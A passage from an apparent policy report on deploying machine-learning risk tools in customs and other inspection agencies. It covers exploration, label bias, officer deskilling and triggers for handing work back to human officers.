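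Temporary stages can also become permanent. Canada's visa triage grew from a pilot for one country into a worldwide system in about four years. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of medical AI in use, found limited evidence of how organisations monitor and retire their models, so there is little to learn from hospitals about withdrawing a tool. The best protection is an expiry date on which the tool switches off unless a named official confirms in writing that it has passed its gate. The agency also has to keep the old method in working order, and the 5% of consignments handled without the tool's advice would help with this.

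The most serious objection is that delay lets violations through. Suppose the port thinks its tool has a 70% chance of adding 20 finds a day and a 30% chance of losing 20. Adopting it immediately would gain an average of eight finds a day, so a 60-day trial in which nobody uses the tool would forgo 480. But without a trial, a bad tool might stay in use for 300 days beyond those 60 before anyone noticed, losing 6,000 more finds. With a 30% chance that the tool is bad, the average loss is 1,800. The trial is worthwhile unless the port would notice a bad tool within about 80 days after the first 60.

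The port can also reduce the number of finds it loses to the delay. If half the consignments get the advice during the trial, the loss falls from 480 finds to 240. The audit of the clear band needs only the tool's scores and random openings, so it can start during shadow running, but it has to start again after a major change to the model. Some tools don't need all five stages. If software only prompts a rescan when an X-ray image is blurred, a mistake wastes a few minutes, and a short silent run is enough.

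## How officers' inspections teach the tool

Once a tool is in use, the agency retrains it on the results of officers' inspections. Each time officers open a consignment, the result becomes a *label*, a record of the correct answer. An unopened consignment gets no label, and the tool helps decide which ones stay unopened. This *selective labels* problem also complicated the research on bail judges. It is worse for a tool that is repeatedly retrained, because gaps in this year's labels affect which consignments officers open next year.

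Suppose 9,000 of the port's 10,000 daily consignments come from importers that officers have inspected before, and 1,000 come from new ones. The tool has no violations on file for new importers, so it ranks them low, and officers open 300 consignments a day, all from known importers. Known importers send 180 of the 200 illicit consignments, and officers find 120 of them. Over the next year smugglers set up new companies, and illicit consignments from new importers rise from 20 to 120 a day. Officers still find 120 in 300 openings, so precision stays at 40%. But the share of all illicit consignments that they find falls from 60% to 40%, and they can't see this change in the port's records.

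The port could discover it by inspecting some cases to learn from them, which researchers call *exploration*. *Exploitation* means inspecting the cases that already look most suspicious. Both use the same 300 openings. *Active learning* is a family of methods for choosing which cases to label so that a model learns as much as possible from each.

How much exploration a port needs depends largely on *drift*, meaning change over time in the cases, offenders' behaviour or officers' skill that makes earlier measurements wrong. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2010) attributes drift in telecommunications fraud both to fraudsters trying to get past the controls and to legitimate customers changing their behaviour. A port would likewise have to keep up with new products and suppliers even if smugglers never changed their methods.

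### The customs study

The most detailed evidence from customs comes from simulations carried out between 2020 and 2022. Kim, Mai and colleagues, in *Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection* (2023), started from DATE, a ranking tool they had developed with the World Customs Organization and its partner countries. In an early result reported in Asia Business Daily's *AI to Detect Customs Deception Introduced* (2020), DATE detected fraud about 40 times more efficiently than full inspection. But when the team piloted DATE in live conditions, they found that drift could ruin its performance.

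Testing a selection method requires the truth about goods that officers would not have opened, which customs services almost never have. Three African countries did have it, because their officers had inspected nearly everything. The study calls them M, N and T. Their records covered 0.42, 1.93 and 4.17 million imports, of which 1.6%, 4.1% and 8.2% were illicit. The researchers replayed these records week by week, hiding each result unless the simulated system chose to inspect the item:

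1. The system trains on one month of inspected imports.
2. Each week it scores the new declarations, predicting both the chance of fraud and the extra tax an inspection would bring in.
3. It selects a share of them for inspection. The share starts at 100% and falls by 10 percentage points a week until it reaches 10%.
4. It learns the results for the selected items only, adds them to its training data and retrains. The latest four weeks of data serve as a check on its performance.

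One version of the system used every inspection on the highest-ranked items. Another used nine-tenths that way and chose the remaining tenth at random.

Kim and colleagues also designed a more selective form of exploration. It gives each declaration an uncertainty score

$$u = 1 - 1.8\,|p - 0.5|,$$

where $p$ is the predicted chance of fraud. The score is 1 when the tool is completely undecided and 0.1 when it is certain either way. It never reaches zero, because a tool can be certain and wrong. The method gives more weight to declarations with a high uncertainty score and a high predicted revenue.

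The method then selects a varied set of declarations. The tool may be uncertain about fifty nearly identical declarations, but it could learn most of what they offer from inspections of just a few. The method therefore represents each declaration by how its inspection result would change the model, and picks declarations one at a time, favouring those unlike the ones already picked.

If the tool secures too little revenue on the latest four weeks of data, its scores are a poor guide to its uncertainty, so the system explores at random until performance recovers. Random choice is also harder to evade for importers who have worked out the model's patterns.

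### What a tenth of inspections bought

The study measures revenue as a share of what a perfect selection of the same number of items would have collected:

| Country | Highest-ranked items only | A tenth chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| M | 59.6% | 61.5% |
| N | 83.2% | 84.0% |
| T | 15.6% | 56.7% |

The gains in M and N are small, so the safest conclusion is that exploration did no harm there. In T, the system without exploration collapsed repeatedly, although its training data kept growing. Trade there was changing quickly. From 2017, for example, a new country of origin replaced the two previous main suppliers of one group of goods.

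The more selective method, with its fallback, scored 60.8%, 83.7% and 57.5%, almost the same as random exploration. Kim and colleagues therefore advise customs services to start with a simple method.

In their breakdown of the inspections in T, each system inspected 410,949 items over five years. The system without exploration took all of them from 1,392 importers. The other used 41,100 inspections for exploration, covering 8,744 importers, and the results led its ranking to select items from 7,944 importers. Of the items that only the exploring system ranked highly, 36.4% were fraudulent, compared with 5.9% of those that only the other system chose. Random selection would have been expected to yield 8.2%.

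The explored items had a fraud rate of less than 6%, and most of the benefit came later, through better rankings. One importer in the records had sent 59 shipments since January 2015, eight of them fraudulent, and the simulation had inspected none of them. In August 2017, exploration selected a shipment from this importer that owed $71 in extra tax. The ranking then caught later frauds by the same importer, including one worth $2,387. Kim and colleagues count 1,652 importers with a similar pattern. The system without exploration inspected only 74 of them.

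Exploration at this rate is slow to find any particular offender. If officers inspect 10% of imports and a tenth of those inspections are exploratory, exploration covers 1% of imports. If those imports are chosen at random, the chance that exploration catches at least one of an offender's eight fraudulent shipments is only about 8%. The method works because there are many offenders and the tool can apply what it learns about one to others.

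### How much to explore

A follow-up simulation, *Customs Fraud Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (Mai, Hoang and colleagues, 2021), used a simpler ranking model and added a fourth country, C. The best share of inspections to devote to exploration was 20% in C, 10% in T, and zero in M and N. The two studies differ in their models and measures, and the follow-up inspected only 2% of imports in M, so its result doesn't cancel the small gains found earlier. It does mean that a service with stable trade may do worse by exploring.

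An agency can't know the best exploration share in advance, so Mai and colleagues built a method that adjusts the share. The method compares the latest declarations with those of the previous four weeks and calculates a drift score from 0 to 1. It considers only exploration shares within 0.25 of that score and favours those that have worked well before. In T, over the last six months, it achieved 39% of the best possible precision, while pure exploitation achieved 9.6%, slightly less than pure random selection. In M, the method achieved 87%, compared with 96% for pure exploitation.

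Exploration made the most difference with unfamiliar traders. Among new importers in T, the adaptive method secured 13.2% of the available revenue, while pure exploitation secured 1.1%. The drift score is calculated from the declarations, so it doesn't change if a smuggler changes what is in the boxes but declares the same goods as before.

Research outside customs is divided on whether exploitation alone is enough. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) cites a study of credit card data in which the model learned most from selecting the transactions most likely to be fraudulent. In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022), Henderson, Chugg and colleagues used audit data from the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and were surprised by how much money pure exploitation recovered. One possible explanation is that the top-ranked cases in those data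 were varied enough to teach the model about the rest. In T, the top-ranked cases came from very few importers.

Even where exploitation finds plenty of violations, it gives a distorted picture of the cases nobody inspected. Henderson and colleagues found that it produced large errors in estimates of how much tax people were underpaying overall, and that a little random selection greatly reduced them. If the agency knows each case's chance of selection, it can also correct for that chance by weighting each result by one over the probability. Say the port opens a random 30 of its 8,500 cleared consignments each day. Each illicit consignment it finds then stands for about 283. Seven finds in 100 days would imply roughly 20 illicit consignments a day in the band, which is the true figure in the port example.

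The agency also has to decide how to mix the two aims. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, propose selecting insurance claims for investigation at random, with each claim's chance of selection proportional to its predicted chance of fraud. In their simulations, this method let the model learn correctly, while always investigating the claims most likely to be fraudulent could leave it permanently wrong.

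At the port, that lottery would reduce the number of illicit consignments officers find from 120 a day to about 86. A consignment with a 50% chance of being illicit would have a 75% chance of being opened, and one with a 5% chance would have a 7.5% chance. If officers instead reserved 30 openings for exploration and filled the other 270 from the top of the ranking, they would still find about 116. A reserved share is therefore the better starting point when openings are scarce, and the random openings that test the clear band can count towards it.

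Choosing which consignments to inspect for exploration is a separate decision from setting the share. The uncertainty score in the customs study is highest at a 50% chance of fraud, but the port opens most of those consignments anyway. A new importer with a predicted 0.2% chance of fraud gets a very low score, even though that prediction may rest on little data. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* recommends concentrating on uncertainty that more data could reduce. Under that rule, the port would explore little on a route with 1,000 past cases, half of them illicit, and a lot on a route with only three past cases.

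Saketos and colleagues build a similar caution into referral. Their system checks the tool's answers only when an expert receives the case, so a few lucky early answers could make the tool look reliable and stop the checks that would correct that impression. Their rule therefore uses a pessimistic estimate of the tool's accuracy until there is enough evidence. In a simpler version, 20 correct answers out of 20 on a new type of cargo would count as 86% accuracy, the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence range. The port would need 59 correct answers in a row before this estimate reached 95%.

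### Learning in live systems

Many customs offices already set aside a small random sample of imports for inspection, according to Kim and colleagues. The IRS has gone further by keeping audits for learning separate from audits for enforcement. Henderson and colleagues describe a research programme that examined about 15,000 tax returns a year, chosen at random within groups based on income and tax credits. Examiners checked these returns almost line by line. The IRS used these results, and not those of ordinary audits, to train the scoring formula behind certain ordinary audits, so the formula was trained on returns it had not selected.

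The IRS has since tried to make the sample more efficient. The US Government Accountability Office's *Tax Gap* (2024) describes a pilot that uses AI to choose returns for the research audits. By August 2025 the IRS had documented how it picked the models and when to update them, but its work on a process for validating updated models had been on hold since at least May because of competing priorities.

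Retraining also depends on having people to do it. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that, amid large staff cuts in 2025, the IRS research unit lost 63 employees who had worked on AI full-time or part-time. The agency had 126 AI projects in its inventory that June and still planned to expand.

Other services train their models on the inspections officers chose to make. In 2025, APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum, published a customs presentation on models for cargo and air passengers. The cargo models learn from past inspections, and a drug-risk model learns from the results of baggage searches, using inputs that include nationality and date of birth. If officers seldom searched travellers of some nationality, the model has little evidence about them, and a low score may only reflect the lack of searches.

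An October 2024 food-safety trial in Hangzhou, China, raises the same issue. *Leveraging AI for fine-grained food safety risk forecasting in sparse data conditions* (2026) compares 100 sampling batches planned by people with 100 guided by a model. The model's plan largely skipped types of premises that it scored as low-risk, such as large supermarkets, which saves effort if the scores are right. The human plan took 23 batches from one category and found no violations, but the true violation rate there could still be about 12%. If inspectors stop sampling a category, they can't estimate its rate more precisely or detect a rise.

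Some research also tries to learn from uninspected cases. *GraphFC* (2023) links customs transactions in a network so that a model can use a small set of inspected declarations together with a much larger uninspected set. This can show that a new importer resembles known offenders, but not whether that importer is breaking the law. The method therefore makes better use of the inspection results an agency already has, but the agency still needs new ones.

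### Whether the labels are right

The customs simulations treated inspection results as correct, but officers do miss violations. Each missed violation enters the training data as a lawful case, so the tool learns to associate effective hiding places with lawful cases.

Examiners can miss large amounts. GAO reports that the IRS adjusts its research audits for underpayment that examiners failed to detect, which raises the estimate of tax that individuals underreport from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. If the adjustment is right, even line-by-line audits found only about half of the underreported tax. The IRS had not analysed why its examiners missed so much, and in July 2025 it was working on a new method for the estimate.

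Differences in strictness between inspectors cause a different error. Suppose 20% of restaurants in each of two districts have a serious violation. The inspector in the first district records 90% of these and the inspector in the second records half, so the data show violation rates of 18% and 10%. A tool trained on these data will send more visits to the first district, where the strict inspector's findings will seem to confirm its prediction. More data collected this way would increase the tool's confidence without correcting the error. Rotating inspectors between districts at random removes the correlation between district and strictness.

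Rotation doesn't reveal how much everybody misses. For that, two officers can check the same sample separately. Say they review the same import declarations for undervalued goods. The first finds 40, the second finds 45, and 30 appear on both lists. The first officer found 30 of the second's 45, or two-thirds. If that holds for all the undervalued declarations, the total is about

$$\frac{40 \times 45}{30} = 60,$$

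and together they found 55. The estimate assumes that one officer's success on a declaration doesn't make the other's more likely. In practice both will tend to miss the best-disguised cases, so the true total is probably higher.

An override is a much weaker label than an inspection. When an officer dismisses a flag and releases the consignment, the log records only the officer's judgement, because nobody has looked inside. If the port's officers judged its 650 daily flags as accurately as the airport screeners judged trays, they would dismiss about 493, of which 67 would be illicit. Recording every dismissal as a false alarm would train the tool to treat 67 of its 160 correct flags as mistakes. The tool would gradually stop flagging the illicit consignments that officers are worst at recognising, and officers would agree with it more often.

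The training data should distinguish three outcomes: an inspection that found a violation, an inspection that found none, and no inspection. Shipments that the tool flagged but an officer dismissed belong in the last group, except for a random sample that the port opens to learn how often its officers are right.

Officers' own choices are valuable because they can reach cases the tool would never suggest. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* describes "guided learning", in which investigators search for fraudulent examples themselves, as a complement to active learning. But the agency has to record why officers chose each case. Revelas and colleagues prove that a model can learn from selected cases as if they were a random sample, provided that selection uses only past results and the case characteristics in the model. Choosing a case because of an informant's tip breaks that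 condition. If officers open frozen fish consignments only when they have a tip, and 30% of those consignments are illicit, a tool whose data leaves out the tips will estimate that 30% of all frozen fish consignments are illicit.

Exploration can also be too demanding for officers. *Implementing Active Learning in Cybersecurity* (2023) points out that analysts are likely to be unsure about the same cases as the algorithm, and may find labelling them frustrating. An officer can usually settle such a case by opening the container, but not by looking again at a blurred X-ray image. Uncertain cases are worth an officer's time if the officer can get evidence the tool lacked.

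### Offenders who learn too

Smugglers can study a tool's choices by sending lawful consignments and noting which ones officers open. If selection depends only on the tool's score, a type of shipment that goes unopened ten times will probably go unopened the next time. Retraining the tool on past seizures makes it better at recognising a method that the smugglers have just stopped using.

Soemers et al., in *Adapting to Concept Drift in Credit Card Transaction Data Streams*, tested a system that balances exploration and exploitation. They used real card payments and simulated ones in which fraudsters changed their behaviour to avoid detection. The system outperformed commonly used models that learn once and stay fixed, particularly when there was drift. Part of that advantage may come from continuous updating rather than exploration. The simulated fraudsters adapted in ways the researchers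 had programmed, and real ones may be more inventive.

Random openings make probing less informative, but at realistic rates they are a weak deterrent on their own. With 30 openings a day among 8,500 cleared consignments, a smuggler who sends 100 has about a 30% chance that officers open at least one. That is a serious threat to someone moving heroin in every box, but a slight one to someone who hides it in one box out of 100. The larger benefit is that a single find gives the tool an example of the new method, which it can use to look for other consignments like it.

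### Inspecting people nobody suspects

Nearly everyone selected by exploration has done nothing wrong. In the port's clear band, 99.8% of random openings would be of lawful goods. Each opening delays a trader whom officers have no reason to suspect, and the benefit goes mainly to the agency and the public. Henderson and colleagues note that critics have attacked random tax audits for burdening compliant taxpayers. In their own tests, the methods that recovered more money also audited fewer people who owed nothing extra and more people with high incomes. Exploration would shift some of the burden back to poorer taxpayers.

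But ordinary inspections also fall heavily on lawful traders. When the port opens its 300 highest-scoring consignments, 180 are lawful. Replacing the 30 lowest-scoring of these with random ones would inconvenience only about four more lawful traders a day, because 85% of the consignments replaced were lawful too. The change mostly shifts the burden from lawful traders who look somewhat suspicious to lawful traders who don't.

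Fairness is one argument for moving it. In country T, the system without exploration concentrated its inspections on 1,392 importers, an average of 295 each over five years. Many of those inspections found nothing, while traders with no record could cheat without being inspected. A lottery gives every trader the same small chance of inspection, and being selected doesn't imply suspicion.

That argument applies to random selection and only partly to active learning. A method that selects unusual or poorly understood cases will pick new firms, small traders and travellers from countries with few visitors much more often than established ones. They may have committed no more offences than anyone else, yet they would be inspected repeatedly because the tool has little data on them. An agency using such a method should limit how often it can select the same person for exploration, and keep part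 of the exploration share purely random.

The intrusiveness of an inspection matters more than how the agency selects people for it. Opening a box for an hour is a minor imposition, and the port can reduce it by scanning first and paying for any damage. Visiting a benefit recipient's home or demanding months of bank statements is a serious intrusion on someone nobody suspects, and the information gained would rarely justify it. A benefits office can still explore by having a second caseworker review a random sample of files using documents it already holds. It should accept that it will learn less about hidden income this way.

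An agency that inspects people at random should say so publicly, tell those selected that they were chosen at random, and keep the selection off their risk records. If the selection stays on record, a later model may treat it as a reason to inspect them again.

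## How the officer's role should change as the tool learns

A division of work that suits a new tool won't suit it for long. The tool improves with each inspection result, smugglers change their methods, and officers get better or worse at the cases they still see. An agency therefore needs a rule for moving work between the tool and its officers, and has to keep applying it.

### The rule for moving work

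A type of case should stay with officers while their measured accuracy on it, less the cost of their time, exceeds the tool's:

$$A_{\text{officer}}(k,t) - \lambda(t) \;>\; A_{\text{tool}}(k,t).$$

Here $k$ is the type of case, $t$ is the date and $\lambda$ is the shadow price of officers' time. This is Wu and colleagues' rule for dividing scarce time, with every term indexed by date. Where some mistakes do more harm than others, as at a port, $A$ should give them more weight.

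In the earlier cargo example, officers classified 90% of machinery images correctly and the tool 70%. Subtracting 10 points for the officers' time gave them a score of 80. Suppose retraining raises the tool to 78%. On last year's figures, officers would keep the machinery images. But if their accuracy has fallen to 86% in the meantime, their score is now 76 and the tool does better. A port that retested only the tool would miss the officers' decline and keep assigning them these images.

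A lead that small may also be chance. If officers and the tool are each tested on 400 images, the difference between them has a standard error of about 2.7 points. The port should move work in either direction only when the lead exceeds a margin, perhaps five points, so that cargo types don't move back and forth by chance.

### From 1,300 ambiguous consignments to 400

Suppose the port's tool improves until it can settle most of the consignments that it used to refer:

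| Band | Consignments before | Illicit before | Consignments now | Illicit now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 8,500 | 20 | 9,350 | 20 |
| Refer | 1,300 | 80 | 400 | 40 |
| Inspect | 200 | 100 | 250 | 140 |

The inspect band now takes 250 of the 300 openings. Suppose the port would find nine more illicit consignments if it filled the last 50 in order of score. Officers who read all 400 referred files do better, finding 16 in about 50 openings, but they are less accurate than they used to be. They once picked out half of the illicit consignments in the referred band and wrongly opened 5% of the lawful ones. Now they pick out 40% and wrongly open 10%. The officers are as skilled as before, but their files are harder because the tool now handles the easy ones.

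Total finds rise from 140 a day to 156, while the number officers add beyond the tool's own ranking falls from 20 to seven. Those seven are worth 35,000. Even if a hard file takes six minutes to read instead of three, doubling the cost, reading the band costs 8,000, so officers should keep it for now.

Reading takes 40 hours a day instead of 65, which frees 25 hours for other work, including exploration. But officers learn less from their own choices, because they now see inside about 50 consignments a day that they picked themselves, down from about 100.

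Recruits lose the most when the tool takes over routine files, because they would have learned on those files. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) argues that people who handle only unusual cases and failures lack the awareness that routine work gives them, yet remain accountable for the outcome. It also warns that automation can cut off apprenticeship, since in many fields people build expertise by repeating narrow tasks.

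### When GPT-5.6 Sol replaces GPT-4o

Agarwal and colleagues estimated how a better tool would change the division of work in their fact-checking experiment. They kept their curve of human accuracy at each displayed probability, and replaced GPT-4o's probabilities with those of GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model of mid-2026, on 5,000 of the statements:

| | GPT-4o, no internet | GPT-5.6 Sol, with web search |
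|---|---|---|
| Accuracy if the tool decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| Accuracy if people decide everything and see the probability | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Accuracy under the best division | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements that go to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

People still receive about one statement in seven, but the gain over full automation falls from 2.3 percentage points to 0.4 (on unrounded figures), a gain that Agarwal and colleagues call negligible. Most of the statements people receive lie close to the cut-offs, where people and the tool do about equally well. For every 100 statements they receive, people add about three correct answers, compared with five before.

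The second row matters more to agencies that promise a human decision in every case. Keeping that promise did no worse than full automation with GPT-4o, but it does 3.4 points worse with Sol, because people overrule a tool that is usually right.

Nobody has tested this prediction on people using Sol. People might trust a stronger tool more, which would reduce the loss. Or the statements that are still difficult for Sol might be harder for people too, which would further reduce what people contribute. When Agarwal and colleagues checked 20 of Sol's apparent errors by hand, 12 came from a wrong or ambiguous label. As a tool improves, bad labels make up a larger share of its apparent errors, so the agency needs better labels to measure its performance.

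The estimate applies best to officers who read the same documents or images as the tool, and poorly to those who can open a container, because opening it gives them evidence that was in no file. Web search gave the participants no such advantage, because Sol could use it too. Accuracy also understates what people add at the port, where seven extra finds amount to less than 0.1% of the day's consignments but are worth several times the cost of reading the files.

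### How much the officer and the tool both know

Suppose the port's original tool flags a consignment, which then has a 25% chance of being illicit, and suppose an officer with the same hit rate and false alarm rate as the tool also finds it suspicious. If the officer's evidence is independent of the tool's, the chance rises to 84%. If both reacted to the same dark patch on the same X-ray image, the chance stays at 25%.

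People often treat shared evidence as independent confirmation, an error economists call *correlation neglect*. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) works out what this error implies for dividing work between a person and an AI tool. Its model measures *overlap*, the share of the tool's information that the person already has. It compares estimates of a quantity, such as a shipment's true value, made by the person alone, by the tool alone, and by a person who sees the tool's estimate but ignores the overlap.

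The table applies their formulas to three levels of overlap. Each number is the strength of the tool's evidence as a multiple of the officer's. Evidence that is twice as strong has half the error variance. The calculation assumes that what everyone knows beforehand is as informative as the officer's evidence.

| Overlap | Officer alone is best | Officer with the tool is best | Tool alone is best |
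|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Never | Up to 2.6 | Above 2.6 |
| 60% | Below 0.4 | 0.4 to 1.2 | Above 1.2 |
| 90% | Below 1 | Never | Above 1 |

An analyst who reads the same image as the tool is near the bottom row. The port should let the analyst decide until the tool is better and then let the tool decide, because showing the analyst the tool's output never gives the best result. An officer who questions a driver is nearer the top row, and even a weak tool can help that officer.

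Amin and colleagues argue that overlap depends mainly on the field of work, so a better model trained on the same kinds of data leaves it roughly unchanged. New sensors can change the overlap, and so could software that interviews travellers. The port could also record what officers observe, such as a driver's changed story, in a form the tool can use.

The model predicts that automation eventually becomes the better choice at every level of overlap if the tool keeps improving and people don't learn to use it better. This happens because of correlation neglect, where people treat overlapping evidence as if it were independent. A person who allowed correctly for the overlap would always add something, so training officers to ask what the tool has already counted would delay the point at which automation is better. The model also takes each side's evidence as given and doesn't account for the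 value of time. It covers who should interpret the evidence before an officer opens a box, so it isn't an argument against opening the box.

### Loss of skill

The best-known evidence that people lose skill when they work with AI comes from colonoscopy. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres that had introduced software to mark possible growths. They compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that across 1,443 such examinations by 19 experienced doctors, the share in which they found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, with a 95% confidence interval for the drop of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

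The study had no control group, so a change in patients or the season could explain part of the decline. According to The Hospitalist, the decline was larger at centres that had started with higher detection rates. Doctors' reliance on the software could explain that pattern, but so could chance, because unusually high rates tend to fall back.

A Norwegian trial did not find the same loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with similar software. They counted examinations that found a growth of at least 5 mm:

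| | Before | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate changed significantly between the first and last periods. The less experienced doctors did better with the software, but the trial couldn't show that they had learned anything lasting from it.

The two studies measured different things, because the Polish doctors were still using the software in other examinations and the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary and disappear once people work unaided again. Their trial was also too small to settle the matter. Its margin of error for the experienced doctors allows a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The experienced Norwegian doctors also gained nothing from the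 software, so they may never have relied on it.

A third study offers evidence against a loss of skill. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) describes 53 doctors over three years at a centre that used software in some examinations but not others. In examinations without it, doctors with high detection rates kept improving and those with low rates showed no significant change. Three years of ordinary experience could have hidden some loss. Together, the studies give agencies reason to measure the risk of skill loss, but they don't show that it is inevitable, and none of them concerns officers.

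In Hospital + Healthcare's *Does routine AI assistance erode endoscopy skills?* (2025), Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, suggests that the unaided doctors in earlier trials may already have lost some skill from using AI. That would have made the software look better than it was. A port could overestimate its tool in the same way if it compares the tool with officers who have used it for a year.

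The rule for shifting work to the tool can make this loss of skill worse. In *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, Huang and Vishnoi (2026) model a person whose skill grows with practice and fades without it, and who hands over more work whenever the tool does better. The person eventually becomes either skilled and independent or unskilled and fully reliant, depending on the starting point. In their main example, where forgetting is strong, someone who starts as skilled as the tool becomes fully reliant if they initially hand over more than a third of the tasks. That threshold falls to a ninth if the tool is rated 0.8 on their skill scale instead of 0.5.

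Huang and Vishnoi did not fit the model to data, so those fractions are illustrations. The mechanism is plausible, though, and *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) makes the similar point that each decision to delegate can be right on present performance while the decisions together widen the gap. An agency can correct for this by adding the future value of practice to the officers' side of the rule. It can also set a fixed share of work for officers to do unaided. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, a fixed share leads to the same long-run skill level wherever the person starts, although that level may be low if the share is small.

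### Changes within a working day

Officers' accuracy also varies from hour to hour. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a workshop with 197 radiologists, who correctly cleared 83% of healthy mammograms in the early morning and 72% in the late morning. The paper's method adapts Mozannar and Sontag's referral rule to let the expert's accuracy change over time. It estimates the current accuracy from the time and the expert's recent results.

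In image-sorting tests with simulated experts, whose accuracy was modeled on that of real annotators, this raised combined accuracy by 0.9 to 3.3 points over a rule that ignored time. Nearly all of the gain came from accounting for how an expert's accuracy usually changes over a session. Withholding the expert's recent results lowered combined accuracy by at most 0.36 points, though those results mattered more when the expert departed from the usual pattern.

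A port could therefore get much of the benefit by scheduling hard files for the hours when officers as a group do best, without tracking anyone individually. Mou and colleagues warn that employers could use individual records to monitor workers. They also note that a system that rarely refers cases to an expert can't detect when that expert has recovered, so a tired officer could lose work for longer than necessary. Giving tired officers a break may work better than adding a new referral rule.

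### Keeping officers in practice

The simplest remedy is to give officers some cases that the tool could settle, without showing them its output. If the port's officers review 100 such consignments a day, at three minutes each, they use five of the 25 hours that the better tool freed. The tool's decision stands unless the officer asks for the consignment to be opened. *Intelligent AI Delegation* recommends accepting small inefficiencies like this, and choosing tasks to suit what each person still has to learn. A recruit would therefore start with easy files.

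Consignments that the port opens at random are especially useful for practice. An officer can judge the image before the consignment is opened and learn the same day whether the judgment was right, and the port can measure the officer's accuracy. Since almost all of these consignments are lawful, the port should mix in archived images of seizures, much as airports insert artificial threats into baggage scans.

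Officers can also practise on live cases by judging each one before they see the tool's marks. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a review of tools that look for nodules in lung scans, argues that this order preserves radiologists' skills. Working in this order added an average of 78 seconds per scan, although the estimate is uncertain enough that there may have been no increase. An extra 78 seconds on each of the port's 400 hard files a day would add about nine hours of work.

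Rotating officers between tasks lets them keep different skills. An officer who spends one week in four opening containers sees what the dark patches on images turn out to be, and an officer who normally opens containers stays able to read images. Too much rotation would leave nobody expert at any task, and the studies above didn't test rotation.

Periodic tests show whether these measures work, provided the tests are large enough. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in officers' hit rate from 80% to 74%, the port would need nearly 800 images of contraband in each round, if every answer counts as separate evidence. Forty officers could each judge 20 of these, mixed with harmless images. The result would describe the group, not individual officers.

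### Later roles

As the referred band shrinks, the officers still assigned to it become examiners of hard cases. They should have more time for each case and more ways to gather evidence, such as asking for documents, phoning the trader, questioning the driver or ordering a new scan. A visa officer in this role would interview applicants whose files don't settle the question. If examiners only review the information the tool has already used, overlap is high and they add little.

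Other officers become auditors of cleared cases. After practice and second looks, about 11 of the port's freed hours remain each day. If the port uses most of them for auditing and has enough inspection bays, it might open 50 randomly chosen cleared consignments a day instead of 30. An audit of 3,000 would then take 60 days instead of 100.

Officers also become the source of reliable labels. They should record what was in the consignment, where it was hidden and how thoroughly they searched, and make any judgement of an image before they see the tool's score. Otherwise the tool's own scores influence the labels it learns from. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* lists better feedback to the AI and time to acquire more valuable expertise among the good reasons for delegating more. By that standard, using the saved staff hours to cut posts does nothing for the tool's future accuracy.

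Finally, some officers hear appeals. An appeal often brings evidence that was missing from the file, so a person is well suited to decide it even where the tool is more accurate on average. That officer should not have been involved in the original decision and must be able to reverse it. Successful appeals can also reveal a faulty rule, but they are a biased sample because people contest refusals and seizures, never a wrong release, and many who have a good case don't appeal.

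### Triggers that return work to officers

An agency should decide in advance what will send work back. The port might use these triggers:

| Trigger | Work that returns to officers |
|---|---|
| Eight or more violations in 30 days of random openings | The 850 consignments a day that the tool has only recently begun to clear |
| Two finds in a week on one route, or with one hiding method | That route, or similar cargo |
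| A new scanner, file format or version of the model | The affected cases, until a silent run gives normal results |
| Officers' blind judgements beat the tool's by the agreed margin | That type of cargo |
| The share of successful appeals doubles | Decisions of that kind |

At 50 random openings a day, the port should expect about three violations in 30 days. If the port checks monthly, chance alone would produce eight or more about once in five years. If the violation rate tripled, the trigger would go off within a month about three times in four.

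The second trigger reacts faster because errors can come in clusters. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, studied AI agents that write code and carry out other tasks. On two sets of records, models that used the history of recent incidents predicted further ones better than models that ignored it. In their approach, each incident raises the expected rate of further incidents, and the effect fades with time:

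$$\text{rate}(t) = \mu + \sum_{s<t} \phi(t-s),$$

where $\mu$ is the ordinary rate, the sum runs over past incidents at times $s$, and $\phi$ shrinks as an incident recedes.

A coding agent can repeat a mistake because the wrong claim stays in its working notes. The port's tool keeps no such notes and scores each consignment separately, but a new smuggling method or a faulty scanner can also cause a run of errors. Yan and colleagues assume that supervisors see incidents promptly, but they note that slow detection lets incidents accumulate and may make steady supervision more valuable. This caveat applies strongly to a port, which may never discover that it let contraband through.

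Returning work to officers also takes staff. Reading the 850 consignments would take more than 42 hours a day, or about six officers. If the port has cut those posts, it won't have the staff to take the work back when the trigger is met. Auditors and officers on practice cases are the natural reserve, since they know the work and can postpone their current tasks.

The port should return the cases to the tool only after it has found the cause and then tested the tool on new cases, with the same margin as for any other move. A quiet week alone is not enough. Yan and colleagues include a penalty for switching in their model for a similar reason, to discourage repeated handovers.

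### A permanent human share, or none

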